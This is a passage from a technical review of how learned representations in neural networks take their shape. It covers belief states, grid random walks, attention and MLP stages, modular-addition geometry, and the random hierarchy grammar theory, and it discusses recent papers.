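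Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with a different one. In the final third of the layers, this shifted the models' predictions to match the new belief state. But next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so the edit changes both, and the team could not establish whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions. The experiment shows that these models can track a simple source in a very long prompt, but it does not show that they represent ordinary text this way.

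*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for belief states in ordinary text by grouping features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and looking for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. A belief state should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group does. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed this test on at least one set of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. One of the five seemed to follow grammatical person, and steering along it changed the text in the expected direction 42 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a random group. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary because there is no known hidden state to compare the results with.

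Even a correct account of pretraining might not predict the relative sizes of the geometry's parts in a finished chatbot. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, pretrained small transformers on HMMs and then trained them on tasks that needed only part of the belief state. The unneeded part's share of the variance fell by up to a factor of 1,000, but most of that part could still be decoded. After supervised fine-tuning, linear maps recovered the part relevant to the next token almost as well as before, while the unneeded information had only 15 percent of its original influence on the model's decisions.

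In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used a known hidden variable with eight states to steer Gemma 2 2B as it wrote 400,000 short documents. Each state pushed the model along a different, unrelated feature direction. The states formed a ring, and the variable stayed in one for about 20 tokens on average before moving to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone. A linear map recovered this transformer's belief state about the hidden variable with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any other state at random, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current state, and only a small part from learning the order of the ring.

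Jerpelea also tested whether the eight states lie on a ring, the counterpart of the month circle. Averaging the vectors for each state gave a clear ring, but traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, could produce this, as in Llama's random-walk grids. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change of state, the ring vanished from the top two components. Fitting one cosine and one sine around the ring still explained 38 percent of the variance between states, more than for any of the other 2,519 possible orders of the states. The average over all orders is 2/7, or 29 percent, so the ring is detectable but faint.

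Pair counts might also explain this ring. If neighbouring states often follow each other within a document, the words they favour will co-occur more often than the words of distant states. The static theory would then predict a circle even if the model did not track beliefs. The control model does not separate the two explanations, because random jumps also remove the ring from the pair counts. Factorising $M^\star$ for the planted text would show how much of the ring is in the counts.

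## Attention and MLP stages in transformers trained on random walks

A random walk with a fixed destination allows an exact test, because the moves so far determine the walker's position and one can calculate the correct probability of every next move. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses these walks to compare a transformer's residual stream with known targets after attention and again after the MLP.

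### Walks with a known destination

The walker starts at the origin of a square grid and takes 20 steps, each one square left, right, up or down. The text is the list of moves. In the basic version, all paths that return to the origin are equally likely. In a second version, the walker ends four squares to the left or right of the origin. In a third, it returns to the origin, but obstacles block the squares at $(\pm1,0)$ and $(\pm3,0)$.

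The team trained 36 transformers with one or two layers on the first eight moves of such walks. All came within 0.015 percent of the lowest possible loss.

The walker's position and the number of steps taken determine the probabilities of the whole future, whatever the order of the earlier moves. The next move alone requires less. Its four probabilities add up to one, so three numbers fix them. These numbers are simplest in the diagonal coordinates $u = x+y$ and $v = x-y$, because every move changes each of them by exactly 1, up or down. In the basic version, $u$ and $v$ change independently and both must return to zero. With $\tau$ steps left, the probability of a move that changes them by $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ is

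$$\tfrac14\Big(1-\frac{u}{\tau}\,\Delta u\Big)\Big(1-\frac{v}{\tau}\,\Delta v\Big)$$

If the walker is at $(3,2)$ after five steps, then $u=5$, $v=1$ and $\tau=15$. A move left lowers both $u$ and $v$, so its probability is $\tfrac14\times\tfrac43\times\tfrac{16}{15}$, or 35.6 percent. The probabilities of moving down, up and right are 31.1, 17.8 and 15.6 percent.

Up to a constant, the log-probability of a move in any version is

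$$-q_u\,\Delta u - q_v\,\Delta v - q_{uv}\,\Delta u\,\Delta v$$

The team calls the three coefficients, which are 0.35, 0.07 and 0 in the example, the effective field. With two possible destinations, the third is generally nonzero. In that case, a walker back at the origin after six steps moves left or right with probability 27 percent each and up or down with probability 23 percent each, which gives $q_{uv}=-0.08$.

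States with different futures can have the same field. With obstacles, a walker at $(-2,0)$, $(0,0)$ or $(2,0)$ can only go up or down, with equal probability, though only one of these squares is the destination. The basic version has few such cases, and by the formula above, different states share a field only at the origin during the first seven moves. Because the two targets differ mainly in how they arrange the states in the basic version, the obstacle version is the better test of whether a network keeps more information than it needs for the next move.

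### Attention averages, the MLP multiplies

After the first attention block, the residual stream is close to a linear function of $x/t$, $y/t$ and $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps taken. In the networks examined most closely, these three quantities account for 86 to 99 percent of the variance between states, after averaging over all paths that reach the same place at the same time.

The head attends almost equally to every move so far. From each move, it reads the sum of a code for the direction and a code for the time. The direction codes are arranged like a compass, with left opposite right and up opposite down. For the moves "right, right, up, right, up", the direction codes average to 0.6 right and 0.4 up, which is the position $(3,2)$ divided by five. The average of the time codes depends only on $t$, and $\log t$ approximates it well.

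The formula for the basic version shows what remains for the MLP to do:

$$\frac{u}{\tau} = \frac{t}{20-t}\times\frac{u}{t}$$

Attention supplies $u/t$, but the factor multiplying it grows from 1/19 after one step to 7/13 after seven. The network therefore has to multiply $u/t$ by a factor that depends on the number of steps, which no linear map can do. Transformers trained on hidden Markov models split the computation between attention and MLP stages in a similar way.

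To compare networks, the team used linear centred kernel alignment, the cosine between two centred Gram matrices, which equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same shape up to rotation and overall size. After attention, the similarity between well-trained networks for different versions of the walk was 0.95 to 0.97, as high as between networks for the same version. The one-layer obstacle networks were the exception, with values as low as 0.72. The similarities dropped sharply after the MLP, for example from 0.82 to 0.43 between the basic networks and the one-layer obstacle networks.

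The shared geometry is less surprising than these numbers make it seem. All the versions use the same four moves, so a head that averages evenly computes nearly the same thing in each version. Even with arbitrary direction codes, the average would contain $x/t$, $y/t$ and the share of horizontal moves. Training only has to remove that share, which the compass arrangement does. The match with the effective field near the output is also partly automatic, as the team acknowledges, because the scores are a linear function of the final vector. The obstacle version gives better evidence, because after attention its networks still separate the three squares that have the same next-step probabilities.

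Pair counts can explain the compass. In the basic version, $u$ and $v$ each rise ten times and fall ten times, in random order. Given one move to the right, any other move in the walk is to the right with probability $(9/19)^2$, or 22.4 percent, and to the left with probability $(10/19)^2$, or 27.7 percent. Up and down each have probability 24.9 percent. The resulting $M^\star$ is unchanged by a quarter turn of the compass, so its eigenvectors are Fourier modes. The pair of modes that places opposite moves opposite each other has an eigenvalue of −0.21, and the other eigenvalues are at most 0.011 in absolute value. Because the large eigenvalue is negative, the static theory predicts the compass only for the form of word2vec with two vectors per word. Even then, the counts do not explain the time code or the MLP's multiplication.

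### Equal loss with a different geometry

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and summarizes what it has read in a hidden state of fixed size. The team trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks, using two common designs, LSTM and GRU. Their losses were at most 0.26 percent above the optimum, and most were much closer. Linear maps could recover both the effective field and the three quantities found in the transformers from the hidden states, but those three quantities explained only 48 to 79 percent of the states' variance. The recurrent networks closely resembled each other, but their similarity to the transformers' stages was about 0.5 to 0.7 in the versions without obstacles and lower in those with obstacles.

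So the data and the loss alone do not determine the geometry. The size of the difference is harder to judge, because $x/t$ and $y/t$ suit a network that averages. A recurrent network could more naturally add up moves and store $x$ and $y$, which are not linear functions of the three quantities. Its hidden state must also serve as both memory and the basis for the output, so the network has no obvious counterpart to the point between attention and the MLP.

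Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, finding the same belief geometry in transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks. However, they joined the vectors from all layers and fitted a linear map to the belief states, which discards everything else in the vectors. The two results are compatible because different architectures can make the same information available without giving it the same share of the variance. That share matters for the static theory because the theory predicts the Gram matrix of the whole vectors.

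In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that if two models with unembeddings give exactly the same probabilities, their final vectors are related by an invertible linear map, provided that the vectors and unembeddings span all the available dimensions. If the probabilities are only nearly the same, the final vectors can be far from related by any such map. The grid networks don't meet the spanning condition, because the probabilities of four possible moves determine only three directions in a vector of 32 or more numbers. Large language models have enough tokens to meet it, but two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. The theorem also covers only the final vectors, so the middle layers can differ even more.

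### Disc, torus and circle

Modular addition shows how a network's architecture affects its early layers. The task is to compute $(a+b) \bmod 59$ from $a$ and $b$. Any two of $a$, $b$ and the result are independent over the full table of sums, so pair counts predict no geometry, as with the XOR source. The networks still learn to place the inputs on circles.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, compared four ways of combining the two input vectors before the MLP layers. A network can add the vectors, join them end to end, or combine them using attention with either uniform or learned weights. If $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the inputs, joining preserves both angles, and all the pairs together form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding gives

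$$2\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right)$$

These points fill a disc. All pairs with the same answer lie on one line through its centre, but sometimes on opposite sides, as with 10 + 20 and 40 + 49, which both give 30. Later layers have to bring the two halves of each line together and move the points away from the centre.

The team proved that the neurons' inputs in the first MLP layer form a disc if each neuron responds to $a$ and $b$ with the same phase, and a torus if the phases are independent. This assumes that each neuron's input is the sum of one wave in $a$ and one in $b$, which earlier work had found to be a good approximation. To check the shapes, they counted connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids. A disc has one piece and no loops, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and one void. They trained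 100 networks with different random seeds for each design and depth:

| How the inputs are combined | First layer | Later layers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | mostly disc | disc or circle | circle |
| Uniform attention | mostly disc | disc or circle | circle |
| Learned attention | mostly disc | disc or circle, with fewer discs | circle |
| Joined end to end | torus | circle | circle |

The method also classified some shapes at the output as discs, but every one checked by hand was a ring with a hole too small for the method to detect.

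Ziqian Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that uniform and learned attention lead to different algorithms. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found almost the same distribution of phases for both in 703 one-layer networks of each design. They conclude that all four designs use one family of shapes, since the disc is a linear projection of the torus. That is a fair description of the algorithm, but the projection changes the distances between inputs and removes the torus's loops. The task's symmetry leads to Fourier modes in every design, but the design determines which combinations of them appear in the first layer.

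According to *Beyond Neural Collapse*, networks learn the output circle instead of equally spaced answers because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Equal spacing gives a lower loss before the penalty, but this advantage stays bounded as the number of answers grows, while the extra penalty grows in proportion to that number. The grid networks, by contrast, learned their geometry without weight decay.

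### From eight moves to large models

The order of the stages has some support in a larger network. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained the 12-layer GPT-2 small on 120-step walks written like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", with new names for the squares in every walk. A linear map recovered grid coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.15 at layer 1 and 0.93 at layer 8. Layers 11 and 12 instead grouped squares by their available moves, and the four central squares merged into one cluster.

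They also set the vectors for all earlier direction words to zero. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in early layers and 100 percent from layer 8 on, so by then the network had combined the directions into a usable position. The same architecture trained to produce shortest paths still depended on the direction words in every layer, so the architecture alone does not guarantee a separate map.

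Other evidence suggests that such a map may help little with new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained five architectures on 100-step walks along a line of five squares, then fine-tuned them on small datasets that assigned a random label to each square. All had learned to make only legal moves. The fine-tuned models were scored on how consistently they gave the same label to histories ending on the same square, with 1 meaning always. The transformer scored 0.48, the lowest of the five, and the LSTM 0.78, the highest. The models tended to group squares that had the same legal next moves. The experiment did not examine the layers, but if a transformer's later layers replace position information with next-step information, fine-tuning may have little position information to use.

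The averaging mechanism probably does not transfer to large models unchanged. Each network trained on about 179 million samples, but only 65,536 sequences of eight moves are possible, so the contexts recurred thousands of times, and the team did not test generalisation. Averaging all moves equally also becomes less precise over long texts, because each move's share of the average falls from a seventh after seven moves to a thousandth after a thousand. Word order also matters in ordinary text, unlike move order in these walks. Claude 3.5 Haiku's counting heads avoid both problems by attending to particular places, such as the last line break.

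The effect of architecture persists in larger models. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared the transformers Pythia and Falcon with Mamba and FalconMamba, which replace attention with a recurrent state. In the transformers, a single direction accounts for a large share of the variance, while in the Mamba models the variance is spread much more evenly. In Jamba2, which has both attention and Mamba layers, the dominant direction's share rose after each attention layer and fell over the following Mamba layers.

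On a smaller scale the models were much more alike. Tokens had similar nearest neighbours at corresponding depths, and sets of vectors for facts of one kind, such as capitals, had similar shapes. But before comparing shapes, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz whitened each model's vectors using a general corpus. This removes much of the difference in size between directions, so the agreement in shape is weak evidence that two architectures would give the month circle and its ripples the same proportions.

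## Layers that reconstruct a nested grammar

A walker's position on a grid is the sum of its moves, so one attention layer and one MLP can track it. Sentences are nested, with words inside phrases and phrases inside clauses, and a network may need many layers to work out their structure. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, an artificial grammar that isolates this nesting. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) extended it to predicting tokens. The theory still relies on co-occurrence, but applies it at each level of the grammar instead of once to pairs of words.

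### A language of eight sentences

The model generates a sentence from the top down. It replaces one hidden symbol with a tuple of $s$ symbols from the level below, replaces each of those in the same way, and stops after $L$ rounds with $s^L$ tokens. Every hidden symbol has $m$ equally likely tuples, which are synonyms because they stand for the same symbol. The rules are random but fixed for a given grammar, and no tuple belongs to two symbols.

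Take a small grammar with two levels and three tokens. The top symbol becomes AA or BB, A becomes "ab" or "ca", and B becomes "bc" or "cb". The whole language is then abab, abca, caab, caca, bcbc, bccb, cbbc and cbcb. The table gives the correlation between the start of a sentence and its last token, which is the probability of the combination minus the product of the separate probabilities:

| Start of sentence | Last token a | Last token b | Last token c |
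|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.0625 | 0 | −0.0625 |
| ca | 0.0625 | 0 | −0.0625 |
| bc | −0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| cb | −0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| c, followed by anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every pair that stands for the hidden symbol A has the same correlations with any token outside the pair, because once the symbol is A, the choice between its synonyms doesn't affect the rest of the sentence. The pairs "ab" and "ca" therefore have the same correlations, although they share no token at the same position. Single tokens can hide this pattern, because a sentence that starts with "c" can start with a pair that stands for A or with one that doesn't, and the two effects cancel.

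A learner that knows none of the rules can recover them from these counts. It groups the pairs whose correlations match and replaces each group with a single symbol, which turns "abca" into AA. The new symbols have stronger correlations than the pairs did. For example, the correlation between A and a final "a" is 0.125, twice that of either pair. In a deeper grammar, AA and BB would have matching correlations with tokens further away, and the learner could merge them into the symbol one level up. A deep network could carry out one such step per layer.

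Like belief states, the hidden symbols show which contexts have the same continuations. In an eight-token sentence made of nested pairs, the last token depends on the first seven through only three symbols: the seventh token, the hidden symbol above the fifth and sixth, and the hidden symbol above the first four.

### How much text each level needs

Correlations get weaker as the common ancestor of two tokens gets higher in the tree. If the ancestor is $\ell$ levels up and each level has $v$ symbols, the typical correlation is

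$$\sqrt{\frac{1-m/v^{s-1}}{v^3\,m^{2\ell-1}}}$$

In a sample of $P$ sentences, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about $1/(v\sqrt{P})$. The real correlation stands out only when the sample is larger than

$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1-m/v^{s-1}}$$

Each further level multiplies this number by $m^2$, because both branches below the common ancestor gain another choice among $m$ tuples. A learner with fewer than $P_\ell$ sentences can't use the tokens at that distance, however long its context window is. For a grammar with three levels, pairs as tuples, $v=32$ and $m=8$, the formulas give these values:

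| Levels learned | Usable context | Sentences needed | Average number of candidates for the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | – | 32 |
| 1 | 1 token | 340 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 3 tokens | 22,000 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7 tokens | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

This grammar can generate about 67 million sentences, and learning all three levels takes about 2 percent of them. Counting each seven-token context separately would require nearly all of them.

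Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on this grammar to predict the last token. As the training set grew, the loss fell in steps, and both the training-set sizes at which it fell and the levels it reached roughly matched the predictions. When they shortened the context window, the loss stopped falling at the step corresponding to the window's length.

They also tested the link between data and usable context on character-level text from Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia. In the Shakespeare text, correlations between characters fall with distance $t$ roughly as $t^{-1.4}$. Since the noise falls as $P^{-1/2}$ with the amount of text $P$, doubling the usable context should take about seven times as much text. When they used this exponent to rescale the losses of transformers with different context windows, the losses fell on a single curve. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the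 statistics of natural language* (2026) adds a second measured quantity, the rate at which uncertainty about the next token falls with longer context, and uses both to predict how fast the loss falls with more data.

These tests support the idea that weak correlations limit the usable context. They are not evidence that a network trained on Shakespeare builds hidden symbols, because the argument depends only on correlations fading with distance, which can happen in text without a tree structure.

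### Which layers ignore synonyms

The artificial grammar allows a more direct test, which is to swap synonyms in the input and see which layers change. The 2023 study did this with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position. Each network had one more layer than the grammar had levels and was trained to name the top symbol. Once the networks had trained on about $n_c m^L$ examples, where $n_c$ is the number of possible top symbols, swaps at level $\ell$ no longer affected layers $\ell+1$ and above.

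The extra layer is necessary because the step is nonlinear. When each tuple is a pair of tokens and each symbol has more than three synonyms, a weighted sum of the two tokens generally can't give the same output for all the synonyms of every symbol.

The best evidence that the networks depend on correlations comes from removing them. Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that left every tuple uncorrelated with the top symbol, but kept the tree and an architecture that matched it. Deep convolutional networks then did about as badly as guessing, in most cases even after training on more than 90 percent of all possible inputs.

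In the top-symbol task, the networks became insensitive to synonyms at all levels with the same amount of data. Cagnetta and Wyart found that networks trained to predict the last token became insensitive one level at a time, at training set sizes around the predicted $P_\ell$.

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) found the same order in four-layer transformers. After each drop in the loss, the final layer's vector depended on a hidden symbol one level higher in the grammar, but hardly on which synonyms had expressed it. These transformers had no MLPs, so attention must have supplied the nonlinear step.

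That test covers only the final layer. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, examined every layer of a GPT-2-style transformer with five blocks, trained on 32-token sentences from a grammar with five levels. They used regression to write each vector as a sum of codes for the 63 tokens and hidden symbols in the tree. In layer 1, every second position represents the hidden symbol above the pair that has just ended. In layer 2, every fourth position represents the symbol above the last four tokens. Layers 3 and 4 match the theory less exactly. For example, layer 3 already contains a partial code for a symbol that the theory expects only in layer 4.

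### Convolutional networks and transformers

Convolutional networks need much less data than transformers to learn the higher levels. Once such a network has learned from pairs near the end of a sentence that "ab" and "ca" are synonyms, the same filter detects them everywhere. The network can then use the stronger correlations between the last token and distant hidden symbols. Beyond the second level, each level multiplies the data needed by $m$ instead of $m^2$. In the grammar with $v=32$ and $m=8$, the third level would take about 175,000 sentences instead of 1.4 million.

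For $v=16$ and $m=4$, the theory predicts that the gap between a network's loss and the best possible loss shrinks as $P^{-1/2}$ in transformers and as $P^{-1}$ in convolutional networks, and the curves measured in the 2025 experiments were close to this. Networks with local filters but separate weights at each position learned the first two steps as fast as convolutional networks, then slowed to the transformers' rate. Convolutional networks therefore seem to keep their faster rate because they use the same filter at every position. Transformers also reuse their weights at every position, but the ones in this study learned a separate vector for each position, and the theory does not model how attention uses those vectors.

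### What has a proof

The formula for the correlations is exact in the limit of large $v$ and $m$. The sample sizes for trained networks come from comparing signal with noise, not from an analysis of training. Cagnetta and Wyart say that no proof connects their strategy to what gradient descent does in a deep network.

For a much simpler case, the 2023 paper does make the connection. Take a two-layer network that reads a single tuple $\mu$ and predicts the top symbol, with each tuple as a separate input. The first gradient step changes a neuron's response to $\mu$ in proportion to

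$$\sum_\alpha a_\alpha\left(N(\mu,\alpha)-\frac{N(\mu)}{n_c}\right)$$

Here $N(\mu,\alpha)$ counts how often $\mu$ occurs with top symbol $\alpha$, $N(\mu)$ is the total count of $\mu$, and $a_\alpha$ is the neuron's output weight. With enough data, synonyms have the same counts, so the neuron's response to them changes by the same amount. Similarly, the first updates to an attention-only transformer copy tables of word counts into its weights.

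*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) extends the proof to all levels for deep convolutional networks. It shows that each layer can learn a stand-in for one level's rules from inputs and labels alone. This result does not cover transformers or next-token prediction.

### When the tree can vary

In all these experiments, every sentence had a tree of the same shape, so the networks never had to infer where a tuple began. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies grammars in which each hidden symbol can produce either a pair or a triple. Two neighbouring tokens can then form a pair, be part of a triple, or belong to two different tuples.

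Grouping by correlation still works when the vocabulary is large, because the real pairs dominate the pair correlations, and subtracting the contribution of pairs from the triple correlations reveals the real triples. Parley and colleagues proved that, given exact statistics, this procedure recovers the rules as the vocabulary grows. The claim that deep networks need a similar amount of data is a conjecture, but the amount that convolutional networks and transformers needed did grow with vocabulary size as predicted.

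Layers also work differently when the tree varies. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers to complete sentences from a grammar with three levels. With a fixed tree and three layers, a linear probe after layer $k$ could predict the last token as well as the best predictor that knows $k$ levels of rules. With 1,872 possible tree shapes, three layers were no longer enough to reach the best loss. In 6- and 12-layer networks, the highest hidden symbol tested became readable only around the middle layers, and the second half of the network gradually improved the prediction.

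This is because a group of tokens can look like a valid tuple by accident, and only the rest of the sentence shows that it isn't one. The network must first build candidate tuples and then use the wider context to choose between them. The one-layer-per-level result therefore applies to fixed trees, which real sentences do not have.

### Predicting whole layers from the grammar

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, derived the contents of every layer from the grammar's rules. They started from belief propagation, an exact method for computing the probabilities of hidden symbols in a tree. In their theoretical network, the early layers compute beliefs about symbols higher and higher in the tree, and the later layers work back down to the next token. The network has $2L-1$ layers for a grammar with $L$ levels.

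The team tested this on pairs of artificial languages with the same upper rules but different lower rules and tokens, so that every sentence had a translation. In both the theoretical network and trained eight-layer transformers, the representations of a sentence and its translation were most similar in the middle layers. The open model OLMo 3 7B showed a similar pattern for English and Polish. The theory also implies that removing the part of a layer's representation that can be linearly predicted from the previous layer should make translations more similar, because this removes language-specific detail carried forward from earlier layers. This held in most layers of OLMo 3 7B and Mistral 7B.

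The derivation comes close to what a theory of deep layers would need, but it leaves some choices open. Doshi and colleagues let each belief fade after the network has used it, and preferred a fading rate of one half because it matched the trained transformers better. Depending on the training data, some transformers instead resembled a shorter scheme with $L+1$ layers. The comparison also used only the ranking of nearest neighbours across languages, which contains much less information about a shape than the Gram matrix does.

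Cagnetta and Acevedo looked for indirect evidence of hidden symbols in real text. A symbol that covers many tokens should keep the vectors at those positions similar. In their artificial grammar, the similarity between positions falls in steps where the hidden symbols' spans end, and persistent codes for those symbols account for 55 to 95 percent of the similarity in layer 4. In five pretrained language models, sparse autoencoder features stay active over longer stretches of text in deeper layers, and distant positions become more similar. Removing one long-lasting feature lowered the similarity by 3 to 13 percent, while removing a short-lived one lowered it by less than 1 percent. But a feature that is active at two positions adds to their similarity almost by definition, and a passage's topic could last just as long without a nested grammar.

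### From clusters to a circle

The random hierarchy model predicts clusters, with all the synonyms of a symbol in nearly the same place. It doesn't predict that the clusters will form a circle or a curve, because random rules put the symbols in no particular order. In Doshi and colleagues' theoretical network, each symbol has its own axis, so the symbols at one level are all equally far apart. Parley notes that the study of varying trees did not examine how the transformer arranges the hidden symbols geometrically. Nava and Wyart's hierarchy in word embeddings is a tree that relates the meanings of words rather than the parts of a sentence.

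The two theories are compatible, though, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that one level of a grammar has twelve hidden symbols, one for each month, and that the correlation $K$ between two of them depends only on the gap between the months. Each symbol has $m$ synonymous tuples. If tuple $\mu$ stands for month $h_\mu$, its correlation with tuple $\nu$ is $K(h_\mu-h_\nu)/m^2$. Now give every tuple the value of a wave at its month. Multiplying by the table of correlations gives

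$$\sum_\nu \frac{K(h_\mu-h_\nu)}{m^2}\,e^{2\pi i n h_\nu/12} = \frac{\lambda_n}{m}\,e^{2\pi i n h_\mu/12}$$

where $\lambda_n$ is the eigenvalue of the same wave for the twelve hidden symbols. All the eigenvalues shrink by the same factor, so the circle and its ripples keep their proportions. The tuples form twelve clusters of $m$ synonyms each, arranged in calendar order. Grouping by context would explain which phrases share a point, and translation symmetry would explain where the points lie. Llama's weekdays, seven separate clusters around a loop, look much like this, though that does not show that a grammar produced them.

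Beliefs can also fall between clusters. After the token "c" in the eight-sentence language, A and B are equally likely, so the belief is halfway between them. That position reflects uncertainty about which symbol is present, whereas a position on the curve for years or character counts reflects an intermediate value. A grammar would produce such a curve only if its hidden symbols had an order and its rules stayed the same when every symbol moved one step along it. Training a transformer on such a grammar would test whether its middle layers put the clusters in that order.
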